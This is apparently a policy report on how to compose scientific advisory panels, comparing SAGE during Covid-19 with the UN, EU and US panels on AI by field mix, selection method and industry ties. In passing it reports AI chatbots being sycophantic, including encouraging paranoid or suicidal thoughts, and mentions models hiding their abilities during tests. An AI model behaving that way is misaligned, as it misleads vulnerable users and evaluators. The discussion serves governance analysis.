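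The Government Office for Science told the inquiry that it had heard no "convincing alternative to the SAGE model", and that many of the doubts about SAGE came from misunderstanding its role. It would accept changes to SAGE's composition and to how its subgroups fitted together, but no fundamental changes. The office was defending its own arrangement, so it had a reason to find the alternatives weak. Its examples support a narrower claim, that many of the worst losses happened after SAGE had given its advice, or because nobody had asked for it.

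### Koppl's argument against a single source of advice

Roger Koppl of Syracuse University argues in *Public health and expert failure* (2021) that SAGE's structure made bad advice more likely because SAGE had a monopoly and drew on too few disciplines. He treats expert advice as a market and starts from the observation that experts have limited knowledge and mixed motives, and that even their honest mistakes tend to favor conclusions that suit them. For example, an economist will search hard for an error when a statistical result is unwelcome, but often less thoroughly when it is welcome.

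Rival experts have a reason to find an expert's error and explain it to the minister they advise. An expert with a monopoly faces no such challenge, so the error is more likely to reach the minister uncorrected. Adding disciplines also helps, because any model of a complicated event leaves out some causes, and people who learned the same kind of model tend to leave out the same ones.

Koppl's best example is how people respond to danger. Economists have long known that people take more care when a risk seems higher, which they call the Peltzman effect. If infections are rising, many people will stay at home before the government tells them to. Koppl says that standard epidemic models generally left this out, including the one in the March 2020 report from Neil Ferguson's team. A model without this effect can give a wrong estimate of how much difference a lockdown makes. An economist working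 beside the modellers might have raised the point while they were building the model, whereas an economist at the Treasury would have seen only the results.

The official guidance for SAGE said advice should draw on scientific, technical, economic and legal disciplines, but its diagram of the emergency system put economic and legal advice in separate boxes from science. Koppl thinks this encouraged people to treat epidemiology as independent of economics. He doesn't think the behavioural group did much to remedy this, because he believes its job was to get people to comply with policy, not to correct the epidemiologists. That slightly understates the group's role. It also considered the risk of public disorder, for example, and its members mixed with the modellers.

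Koppl would set up three competing teams inside SAGE, bring in more disciplines, and appoint a "red team" to attack whatever conclusion the others were approaching. SAGE did something similar to the three-team proposal during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when it reviewed the work of three independent groups of modellers. The number three also comes from an experiment Koppl ran with colleagues, in which extra independent opinions improved results only if there were at least three of them, and a fourth added nothing. One experiment is weak evidence for an exact number. His demand that the teams work separately is easier to defend, because teams that make the same mistakes will agree with each other, and a minister may mistake their agreement for proof.

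Other parts of Koppl's argument are weaker. His clearest example of failure is that the government didn't properly weigh the economic costs of lockdown, and he cites a 2021 report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. But the committee was telling the Treasury to do rigorous analysis and publish it. The Treasury already had plenty of economists, and adding a few more to SAGE wouldn't have made it publish anything. Koppl also defines an expert as someone paid for an opinion, which doesn't fit SAGE well because its participants were volunteers.

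Sources disagree about whether SAGE had a monopoly on scientific advice. The Government Office for Science says that it neither had nor wanted one, because the health department had its own scientists and most other departments had their own scientific advisers. But the Institute for Government describes SAGE as the "single source" of coordinated scientific advice to COBR and the cabinet. Both can be right, because ministers could hear from other scientists, but only SAGE had the task of giving them an overall account of the science.

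Koppl's argument supports giving the same question to more than one team, each with a good range of disciplines. People sometimes use it to argue for a separate group for each field, but it doesn't support that. A modelling group and a behavioural group answer different questions, so neither can catch the other's mistakes, and if anything each has a small monopoly on its own question.

### Many fields without integration

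Not every country neglected economics as the UK did, but gathering more fields caused other problems. Roger Pielke writes in *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* that Italy assembled advisers from public health, social science and ethics but did not integrate the work of these "disparate groups" into coherent advice. Pielke takes part in a project in which more than a hundred researchers are comparing pandemic advice across almost 20 countries, and this finding comes from one of its first studies. The finding is stated only briefly, and we can't tell from it whether Italy would have done better with fewer groups or with someone in charge of combining their work.

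Competing groups also formed without government planning. Scientists in the UK set up Independent SAGE to challenge the official advice, and critics in Sweden formed a similar group. Pielke calls these "shadow" advisers and notes that many had real expertise, although some promoted fringe or political views in scientific language. If an official panel leaves out a respectable opinion, its supporters may therefore argue for it in the newspapers. Koppl might welcome the extra competition, but a minister then has to judge a rival group that nobody selected and whose members may share a political aim.

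### How AI panels divide the subject

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranged the findings of its July 2026 report in seven areas:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications, meaning science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
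- management, governance and reliability

Several of these subjects need more than one field. Economics has its own area, while other social sciences are spread across at least three. Security shares an area with the environment and with AI systems that don't behave as people intended, and the environment gets less space than security. In that chapter, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives about two pages to a case study of the hacking abilities of advanced models. Energy, water and electronic waste get one bullet point out of six, plus a mention elsewhere, and the summary at the top of the chapter leaves out the environment. At the end of the report, the panel names the environment as a possible subject for a separate brief, which would be a sensible way to fill the gap.

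The report covers a narrower range of security research than a ministry would, because the General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters. It leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological threats. A government that relied on the panel would need to seek advice on these subjects elsewhere, probably from people who can read secret material.

Sycophancy shows how hard it would be to assign each subject in the report to a single field. AI systems are often sycophantic, which means that they reinforce what a user already believes, whether or not it is true. The panel treats this as a failure of training, which machine learning researchers study, and adds that attackers can exploit it, which concerns security researchers. The chapter on human flourishing describes it as a danger to people in mental distress, which psychologists study, because an agreeable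 chatbot can encourage paranoid or suicidal thoughts. Three separate field groups could each write a competent page about sycophancy without anyone asking whether a change in training that protects distressed users would also stop the attackers.

Before the UN created its panel, researchers at Oxford proposed a more elaborate structure. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended a central committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups, each with about as many members, to cover capabilities and risks, impacts on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. That makes up to about 100 people, compared with 40 on the panel the UN eventually appointed.

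To integrate the groups' work, the proposal would have a member of the central committee chair each working group, so every group would be represented when the committee wrote its annual report. The committee would also include generalists to draft that report from the groups' work. Each group would publish a draft of its own report before the committee had finished with it, so readers could check what the committee left out. Morse and colleagues also wanted all the reports to include every credible position, partly so that the committee could agree on a text.

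The groups would still divide some questions awkwardly. Deliberate misuse of AI falls under capabilities and risks, while effects on society fall under impacts, so a study of attacks on hospitals would belong to both. Morse and colleagues also suggest balancing disciplines across the four groups rather than within each one. That makes recruitment easier, but it would permit a capabilities and risks group with hardly any social scientists. Such a group could estimate how well an attack works but lack the expertise to estimate how many people would try it.

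### The case for separate representation

The best reason to give each field its own group is that small fields otherwise get very little time. Machine learning researchers are the natural first choice for a panel on AI, and once they are the majority, they will tend to find their own questions the most interesting. A lone sociologist can speak at every meeting and still not change the agenda. If the social scientists have their own group, they can choose their questions, argue among themselves about weak evidence and bring the central panel work they have already checked. SAGE's environmental group did this with the risk at one metre, which would have been hard to work out in a general meeting about the whole epidemic.

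Separate groups can also expose mistakes if they answer at least one question in common. For example, a convener might ask both the machine learning group and the security group how likely an AI-assisted attack is to get into a typical hospital's network. If the machine learning group says 40% and the security group says 5%, someone has to explain the difference. The machine learning researchers may have tested models on an undefended network. On a mixed panel, the security researchers might have heard the 40% estimate first and moved towards it, and the panel would never have learned how far apart the two groups started.

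Another reason to put security experts in a separate group is that some of their evidence is secret. The UK keeps SAGE's minutes classified when an emergency involves national security, as it did after the 2018 chemical attack in Salisbury. A small group with clearance can examine intelligence reports that a panel of 40 people from many countries can't, but the other members then have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

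### The case against it

Opponents of separate groups can first argue that the boundaries between fields are unclear. Koppl wants more disciplines but admits he can't say what a discipline is. A convener could count chemistry as one field, or organic chemistry, or computational organic chemistry, and no rule settles which. AI has the same problem, since one person may test a model's safeguards at a machine learning conference one month and at a security conference the next. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that training failures and security weaknesses "interact and compound", so separating the two fields would split an important risk between two groups.

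A reserved seat may also change how its occupant behaves. An economist who sits on a panel as an economist may feel obliged to stress economic effects even when they are minor, or to defend colleagues whose work she doubts. Members of the UN panel serve in their personal capacity, and SAGE chose its participants for expertise and didn't try to represent the four nations of the UK in proportion. Both arrangements discourage people from acting as delegates. Nobody seems to have measured how much reserving seats by field encourages this behavior. But in the surveys by Karger and colleagues and by Murphy and colleagues, opinions varied more within fields than between them, so there would usually be no single "view of economists" for a delegate to present.

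The most serious objection to separate groups is that the more separate the experts are, the more officials have to combine the advice themselves. Officials may lack the knowledge to do this well, and they know which answer the minister would prefer. In the summer of 2020, ministers had both scientific and economic advice and still launched a restaurant scheme without asking about its effect on infections. Italy had a wider range of advisers but nobody who combined their work. When two experts on a mixed panel disagree, they at least do so in front of people who understand the disagreement.

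### When each design is the better choice

A mixed panel without reserved seats suits a narrow question and a short deadline. If a ministry has three weeks to decide whether hospitals should switch off a particular AI tool, a panel of eight well-chosen people will do better than a set of committees. However, nothing in this design will correct a bad selection by the convener.

Reserving seats for particular fields makes more sense on a standing panel with a broad remit, because the people who choose its members will change over the years and each will have favourites. On an AI panel, reserved seats matter most for security and the social sciences, and less for machine learning, whose researchers are unlikely to be left out. Two people from each field with reserved seats are much better than one, and the remit should say that they are there for what they know and don't speak for their colleagues.

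Specialist groups under a central panel are useful when the work is long and technical, as epidemic modelling was. SAGE's experience suggests that the groups should share some members and that their chairs should attend the central panel's meetings. The groups should also publish their own papers, so that outsiders can see what the central panel left out. For AI, it would usually be better to form each group around a problem, such as attacks on hospitals or the effect of chatbots on teenagers, and to include people from several fields. A group of only machine learning researchers is useful for work specific to their field, such as checking whether a test of a new model was sound.

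Wholly separate panels are rarely the best way to cover several fields, because they leave the hardest part of the science to the minister's office. They are useful when the evidence is secret, or when a decision is so important that the government wants two independent answers to the same question. In the second case, both panels should be mixed, and someone with enough technical knowledge should be responsible for finding out why their answers differ, with the authority to call both panels back to explain.

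## Choosing the members

A convener who has set aside two seats for security research still has to find two good security researchers who have the time and want to serve. The chair can invite people through personal contacts, governments can each nominate someone, or the convener can advertise for applicants, with or without listing the specialisms the panel needs. Recent panels have used all four methods, with quite different results.

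### Inviting people through personal networks

SAGE relied on invitations. Vallance convened its first Covid-19 meeting on 22 January 2020, and he and Whitty assembled the experts quickly, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the public inquiry's report on how the UK's governments made decisions during the pandemic. There was too little time to advertise the posts and sift applications.

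In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that SAGE had no systematic process to ensure its expertise was broad enough. SAGE had recruited through "existing networks and professional connections" and relied on people who could free up time from their normal jobs, according to the inquiry's summary, which the local news blog East Devon Watch reprinted in *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

Vallance had a background in medicine and pharmacology, and Whitty is an epidemiologist, so they were better placed to know who was good in those fields than in, say, ventilation. The need for free time also favours academics, who can often postpone their research, over a hospital's head of IT or a consultant who bills by the hour.

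It is hard to tell how much damage this did. Hallett judged SAGE's advice to be high quality and saw no need for fundamental change. More than 350 scientists contributed to its work over 105 meetings, and it added subgroups on subjects such as social care as it went. Personal networks are probably a good way to find excellent people in fields the chair knows well, but a much worse way to find out which fields are missing. A machine learning researcher who chaired an AI panel could name the best people at testing models, but might not know any criminologists who study ransomware gangs.

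Hallett recommended that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts from all four UK nations who are willing to advise in an emergency, and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. The UK Government (2026) replied in March that the office already had a register and would revise how it selects experts during 2026. It promised only to explore open calls, which it called a "longer-term ambition". It worried about how many people might apply, what it would cost to assess them, and whether officials could still use a very long register in a crisis.

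Those worries are sensible, but a register doesn't solve the problem if the people who suggest names for it come from the same networks as before. The government also mentioned the cheaper option of advertising only for expertise that the register lacks. For AI, that might mean inviting applications from people who have helped hospitals recover from cyberattacks, but not from every machine learning researcher in the country.

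Hallett also wanted the government to pay advisers whose work for it takes them away from their jobs. The government has promised guidance by 2027 on when it might compensate their employers. Members of the UN's AI panel are unpaid, whereas the EU pays members of its AI panel for specific tasks.

### Asking governments to nominate people

The members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel were nominated. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists one member from each of 30 countries and one each from the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The members promote the report's findings in their own countries.

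Judging by job titles, 14 of the 30 countries nominated someone from a ministry or another government body. Kenya chose a deputy director in its ICT ministry, and the UK chose its chief scientific adviser. The other nominees include professors, heads of research institutes and Sony's chief technology officer. No nominee's title includes security, economics or psychology, although one is a professor of digital law. Nominees may have expertise that their titles don't show, but the gap is unsurprising because each government fills one seat and none is responsible for the mix. If they all pick their most senior person on AI, the panel may end up with 30 people who know roughly the same things.

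Nomination does give a panel a route into government. The deputy director in Nairobi can probably bring a finding to a Kenyan minister more easily than a professor in Montréal can. Because Bengio's team writes the report and the nominees only comment on it, the convener can choose the writers for their knowledge and still give governments a say. Nomination would be riskier for a panel that writes its own findings, because nobody else could make up for what the nominees didn't know.

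### Advertising for applicants

The UN chose its scientific panel through an open call. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments told the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates along with the UN's office for digital technologies.

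The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. The General Assembly also wanted candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and it asked the Secretary-General to consider governments' nominations. It barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same institution. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

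The General Assembly set no such numbers for research fields. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* mentioned AI security twice and also invited people who study AI's effects on society and the economy. Security researchers and economists therefore knew they could apply, but the selectors didn't have to choose any. The criterion of an "interdisciplinary perspective" doesn't guarantee a mix of fields, because it applies to each member separately. A panel of 40 computer scientists who work with doctors could meet it without including an economist.

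Governments had the final say on membership. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. It had objected to the panel itself, rather than to particular members, as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, with Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, whom it couldn't vote against separately because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole.

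The vote gave the panel the backing of 117 governments, which advertising for members could not have done. But it was a poor check on the choice of members, because a government that noticed a missing research field could only accept all 40 people or vote against them all.

### Who the UN chose

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member but doesn't assign members to fields, so the classification below is the author's own, based on the main field in each biography. The first category is wider than machine learning research because it includes all of computer science and people who apply AI to problems such as health care.

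| Main field | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computer science | 33 | Bengio and 32 others |
| Security research | 0 | None |
| Social science | 2 | Sonia Livingstone (children's rights online) and Andrei Neznamov (AI governance) |
| Natural science and medicine | 3 | The physicists Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús, and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician |
| Philosophy and journalism | 2 | Mark Coeckelbergh and Maria Ressa |

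Some of these members could have gone under a different field. Lior Rokach studies machine learning for cybersecurity, health care and bioinformatics, and only his biography mentions cybersecurity. Leslie Teo leads the development of an AI model in Singapore but was previously chief economist of the investment fund GIC. Aleksandra Korolova and Hoda Heidari are computer scientists who also study AI's place in society. Juho Kim, Rita Orji, Alvitta Ottley and Mennatallah El-Assady study how people use computers, which overlaps with psychology. Mateen and Orús could have gone under AI, and Neznamov's work on governance may be closer to law than to social science.

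If we count Teo, Korolova, Heidari and the four members who study computer use under social science, that field has nine members. If we also move Rokach to security, AI and computer science has 25 members left, and security has one of the 40 seats on this generous count.

This matters because the panel's first report had to cover both security and the economy. Short biographies leave a lot out, and some of the computer scientists may well have worked on security. The panel can also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. That is an easy way to fill a gap, but an outsider who comments on one draft can't insist on a correction in the next. We don't know how many security researchers applied, so we can't tell whether the selectors passed them over or had few to choose from.

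### Naming the specialisms in advance

The EU did more to specify what its AI Act panel should know. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for 60 experts. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do and what effects they have
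- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards and other ways to reduce risk
- misuse and other risks once a model is in use, such as help with biological weapons, manipulation and discrimination
- the use of AI in cyberattacks
- AI companies' own security, including the theft of models
- risks that come from the models themselves, such as deception and loss of control
- measuring the computing power used to train models

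Two of the eight areas in the European Commission's call belong to security research, so security researchers who read it could clearly see that they were wanted. Social science has no area of its own. Economic impact analysis appears only as an example under evaluation, and manipulation is one of many examples under misuse. The Commission also set no minimum number of members for any area. The list therefore helps to attract suitable applicants and remind selectors which fields to look for, but it doesn't reserve seats. The Commission says that the members it appointed in June 2026 cover all eight areas.

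Including experts in an area among the panel's 60 members may still not be enough to cover it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission can give each task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. An opinion on AI attacks against hospitals might therefore come mainly from three people, so someone has to check the mix of fields again for each task.

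The regulation is much more exact about nationality. The panel should have between one and three nationals from each of the 27 EU countries and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply. Together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the members. If every country has a qualified applicant, the minimum of one each commits 30 of the 60 seats before anyone considers fields. The Commission can depart from the rule where necessary to cover the required expertise, so field has priority on paper. Of the current members, 49 come from EU countries, Iceland or Norway. Every EU country has at least one member and seven have the maximum of three, while Liechtenstein has none.

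Spreading seats across countries doesn't necessarily spread them across institutions. Three members of the EU panel work at one Cambridge research centre and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. The five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so the nationality rule didn't prevent this concentration. The UN's limit of two members per institution would have ruled out one of the three current employees. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, also counts ten of the 60 panel members as its own. That is less worrying, because a network that large will supply many members of any AI panel.

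Some people also serve on more than one panel. Bengio, who helps lead both international assessments, is a member of the EU panel too. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, was India's nominee to the advisory panel in 2024 and now sits on the UN panel. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a minister shouldn't treat it as three independent opinions, even though the shared members may well have been the best candidates each time.

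The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Example | What it secures | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | SAGE | Speed, and strong people in fields the chairs know | Fields and institutions the chairs don't know |
| Nomination by governments | AI Safety Report's advisory panel | A route into each government | The mix of fields, since nobody chooses the whole group |
| Open call with general criteria | UN panel | A wide pool, and balance by country and sex | Small fields, unless the selectors count them |
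| Open call with listed specialisms | EU panel | Applicants with the skills on the list | Skills left off the list, and the number of people in each area |

The main drawback of an open call is that it is slow. The UN took about four and a half months from opening its call to appointing its members, and the EU took almost a year. A standing panel can wait that long, but a government in a crisis can't, so Hallett's idea of keeping an openly recruited register ready makes sense.

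### How easily a small field gets missed

A convener might hope that a large and varied pool of applicants will produce a varied panel without any rules about fields. A short calculation shows how often this fails. Suppose 10% of a large pool are security researchers, and the selectors fill 15 seats without regard to field. Each seat has a 0.9 chance of going to someone else, so the chance that the panel has no security researcher at all is:

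0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21, or 21%

The chance of exactly one security researcher is 15 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 34%. Adding the chance of none gives a 55% chance that the panel has fewer than two, even though such panels average 1.5.

The convener would have to expand the panel from 15 seats to 46 to bring the chance of having fewer than two such members below 5%. Reserving two of the original seats would guarantee two, provided that two good candidates apply.

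Selectors don't choose at random, and they might notice that nobody on the panel knows about security. But they might also do worse than random selection. If most of them are machine learning researchers, they will recognise the best names in their own field and may underrate a security researcher who has published little because her work is confidential.

The same arithmetic shows why we should be careful about criticising the UN's selectors. If security researchers made up 10% of the applicants, a panel of 40 chosen without regard to field would include none of them only about 1.5% of the time. If they made up 5%, the panel would include none about 13% of the time. So if few security researchers applied, a panel without any is fairly likely even if the selectors weren't prejudiced.

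### Filling seats from a coverage table

A convener can work out what the members need to be able to judge instead of setting a quota for each field. The coverage table for attacks on hospitals had nine cells in which one of the three fields led or contributed. Suppose the health ministry decides that eight are essential and that it can do without the ninth, a machine learning researcher's opinion on real hospital defences. It wants two competent members for each of the eight, so it has 16 places to fill.

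Sixteen places don't require 16 people, because many experts can fill more than one. If each member covers 1.6 cells on average, 16 ÷ 1.6 = 10 people are enough. The ten below would do it:

| What members must be able to judge | Field | Two members who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| How well a model attacks a copy of a hospital network | Machine learning | Model tester; safeguards researcher |
| Whether the copy is realistic | Security | Model tester; penetration tester |
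| Whether an attack would get past real defences | Security | Penetration tester; hospital security manager |
| Whether staff follow security procedures | Social science | Hospital sociologist; health services researcher |
| What known criminal groups are doing | Security | Threat analyst; incident responder |
| Who else would attack, and how often | Social science | Criminologist; political scientist |
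| How long recovery takes | Security | Hospital security manager; incident responder |
| How the hospital would cope, and who would come to harm | Social science | Hospital sociologist; health services researcher |

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and incident responders help them recover after a real attack. Six of the ten members cover two cells each and four cover one. Two members are machine learning researchers, four are security specialists and four are social scientists, which is a very different mix from the UN panel's. The difference comes partly from the question the panel has to answer. A ministry that wanted to know whether models can hide their abilities during tests would need far more machine learning researchers.

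On a panel of 15, this leaves five seats. The ministry should give two of them to clinicians, who are needed to estimate the medical harm. It can use the other three for a chair who runs meetings well, or for people from regions or kinds of hospital that the first 12 members don't know.

The calculation depends heavily on members covering an average of 1.6 cells each. If they cover only 1.2, the ministry needs 14 people and has room for just one clinician. If they cover one each, it needs 16, which is more than the panel can hold. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate what they can cover, so the convener should ask for evidence for each cell they claim, such as a publication or an attack they have dealt with. The EU required applicants to give evidence for only one area.

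The table also shows that the same two people cover both questions about how hospital staff behave, which a count by field would not show. If they trained together and make the same mistake about nurses, nobody else on the panel is well placed to notice. The ministry could use one of its spare seats for a third person with a different background.

### Why one member from a field isn't enough

During the pandemic, Northern Ireland's scientific advice depended heavily on Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, who was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Northern Ireland had no group of its own to interpret SAGE's advice for its ministers until he set one up on 27 April, and Hallett concluded that this work had had to wait for his return. Sir Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, told the inquiry that small jurisdictions have too many "single critical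 points of failure". Hallett added that very few people, if any, could challenge those in charge from an informed position.

Young and McBride were senior officials, not members of a large panel, so the comparison is loose. But an AI panel with only one security researcher has the same two problems. If she misses one meeting in five, the panel has no security expertise at those meetings. If there were two security researchers who each missed one meeting in five, independently of each other, both would be absent from only one meeting in 25. And when a lone researcher does attend, nobody can tell whether her judgement is standard in her field or peculiar to her.

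Two people don't completely solve this second problem. Suppose security researchers are evenly split over whether AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Two chosen at random will agree half the time, and the rest of the panel may then assume that the whole field agrees with them. Three will all agree only a quarter of the time. If the convener knows that a question is controversial, choosing people who are known to disagree is better than relying on chance.

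The EU keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to replace members who resign or whom it dismisses, and it aims to preserve continuity of expertise when it does so. The General Assembly's resolution made no such arrangement for the UN panel, whose members serve three-year terms. Even without a reserve list, a convener with a coverage table can see which cells a departing member leaves uncovered.

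### Balancing field against country, sex and sector

The UN's 40-member panel is balanced by sex and nationality but badly unbalanced by field. The General Assembly set a firm limit on nationality and asked for gender balance, and anyone can check both from a list of names. Fields are harder to count, as the doubtful cases above show, so a convener can more easily neglect them without anyone complaining.

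These aims can be met together, because the same person can help with several of them. A security researcher from Uganda improves the panel's balance by field and by country. But a small field can run out of suitable candidates. Suppose a panel has 300 applicants, of whom 30 are security researchers. If a fifth of those are women, there are six, and if a third of the six come from regions that the panel still lacks, there are two. A convener who fills the machine learning seats first and then looks for a woman in security from an unrepresented region will have only those two to choose from, and they might both be weak candidates.

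A convener does better to fill the small fields first, while it is still possible to take the strongest candidates, and then balance the panel by country and sex using seats in fields with many applicants. If the pool has 200 machine learning researchers, some excellent ones will be women from almost any region. The EU's rule on sex suits this approach because it gives preference to the underrepresented sex only when two candidates are equally qualified. The UN's limit of two members per country is less flexible and could exclude a third American who was the only applicant with a particular skill.

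On questions about how people use AI, knowledge of a place is often part of the expertise. Geography is therefore not a purely political demand, and the coverage table should include it. A researcher who has only studied well-funded German hospitals may not realise that a hospital elsewhere has no security staff, or that it still keeps paper records and would recover faster than expected. Local knowledge matters much less for checking whether a test of a model was sound.

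When a seat is meant to give a group representation, the convener can provide it outside the panel. Hallett recommended that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland send a few representatives to SAGE's meetings from the start of an emergency, and that SAGE decide from their expertise whether each takes part fully or only observes. The UK Government has since changed its guidance so that the three governments' chief scientific advisers can observe from the start. The EU has set up an Advisory Forum, separate from its scientific panel, where companies and civil society groups sit alongside academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent places on the forum. Because the forum represents different sectors, the Commission can choose the scientific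 panel's members for their expertise.

A convener can also let outsiders check the panel's balance before the members are appointed. The UN announced its 40 names on 4 February 2026, as IISD reported, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later. If the Secretary-General had published a coverage table with the names and allowed a month for comments, security researchers could have pointed out the gap in time to fill it.

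## Handling industry ties and political control of membership

Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that build them. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may study a model for months before its release and learn which tests it failed, while a professor usually gets to use it only when the public does. But the engineer's salary, and often her shares, depend on how well the company does, and both could lose value if a panel finds its models dangerous. Some outside researchers have a milder conflict of interest because a company funds their work or gives them early access to its models.

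The government that appoints a panel can also distort its advice by replacing members whose conclusions it dislikes. A minister may use those members' industry ties as a pretext for removing them.

### Interests, opinions and loyalties

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, set out who may sit on their committees in the *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021). The policy defines conflicts of interest as financial. A person has one if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect her investments, or those of her spouse or dependent child. She also has one if it could affect a company that currently employs her, pays her for advice or funds her research with conditions attached. Investments worth less than $15,000 don't count, but any amount of pay does. For example, a professor whose contract lets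 Google block a paper could not serve on a committee about AI, but an unrestricted Google grant awarded on merit would not disqualify her.

A strongly held view doesn't disqualify anyone who is open to changing it. A researcher who has written that advanced AI will probably kill everyone could serve if new evidence could change her mind, although the Academies might also need to appoint a sceptic.

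Institutional loyalty is harder to identify because someone can feel it without being paid. The Academies treat close association with a group that has taken a strong position much like a strong personal view. Members must also disclose ties from the past five years to such groups and to companies with a financial stake. A former director of a charity that campaigned to pause AI development could serve, but readers of the committee's report would know about the connection.

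The watchdog group POGO (2021) called the Academies' definition of a conflict of interest too narrow and complained of "potentially gaping loopholes". On an AI panel, the most obvious loophole would be for people who recently left the industry. An engineer who resigned and sold her shares last week no longer has a conflict under these rules, though she has to disclose her former job.

It is less clear how much industry ties affect a committee's conclusions. In 2006 CSPI, a US consumer advocacy group, accused the Academies of "serious breaches" of their duties to avoid direct conflicts and seek balance. CSPI had reviewed 21 committees and found that about one in five members had direct ties to an industry with a stake in the outcome. It found no evidence that these ties had altered any findings, but a committee that has become too cautious may leave no trace of what it decided not to write.

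### What US law means by a balanced committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups that advise the president or federal agencies. It requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view its members represent and the functions it performs, as quoted in Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr Panel Picks*. It also bars the official who appoints the members from inappropriately influencing the committee, according to IFLScience's *RFK Jr's Child Vaccine Policy Changes and Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked*.

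The act doesn't specify how to measure balance, and some judges have been reluctant to judge it. In 1989 three appeals judges in Washington wrote separate opinions on whether a food safety committee needed consumer advocates, and one judge thought courts shouldn't decide the question. In 2008 another appeals court refused to decide whether trade committees needed a public health representative, because it found no standard in the law to apply.

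The act may also not cover the most powerful panels. In *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, a case about vaccine advice, Murphy (2026) ordered both sides to explain whether the act applied. The year before, the Supreme Court had said that a similar health body stopped being an advisory committee once Congress let it issue binding recommendations.

### Two American panels with many company members

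The National AI Advisory Committee looked fairly mixed when the Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members in April 2022. Members of the public had nominated them, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Judging by the employers that Government Technology lists, 12 members came from technology companies, seven from universities, six from non-profits and foundations, one from a trade union federation and one from a software industry lobby.

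Company staff were a minority on the committee but a majority in the working groups most concerned with risk. The government's web page *National AI Advisory Committee* lists six people in the working group on preparedness and AI's future, four of them employed by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and DataRobot. Four of the six members of the group on safety, trust and rights also worked for companies. Civil rights organizations mostly took part as invited experts at briefings in June 2023. Most members' terms ended in April 2025, which may be why the committee had no meetings scheduled that summer.

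In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise organisations such as power companies and airlines on using AI safely. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* lists the heads of 12 companies among the board's 22 members, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board because of their experience and their power over how AI develops.

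Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, objected that these developers mostly kept their models closed. They had a business reason to advise against open models, which anyone can download and alter, and could present that advice as a safety measure. He exaggerated when he described the board as almost exclusively company leaders, since it also included several government officials. But his objection is valid for any question on which the companies compete. It matters less for questions such as how an airline can introduce AI without disrupting its flights.

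On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department removed all members of its advisory committees. This appears to have ended the board in its first year.

### Who advises the US government in late 2026

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is now the closest thing the US has to an official panel on AI. Trump named its first 13 members in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Twelve are executives, and the physicist John Martinis is the only academic researcher, according to a count cited in Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

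Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs the council with the investor David Sacks, said that it "unites America's brightest minds", Scientific American reported. Executives can be experts. Brin, Huang and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, for example, all belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The council can also grow, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) allows up to 24 members and promises people from industry, academia and government.

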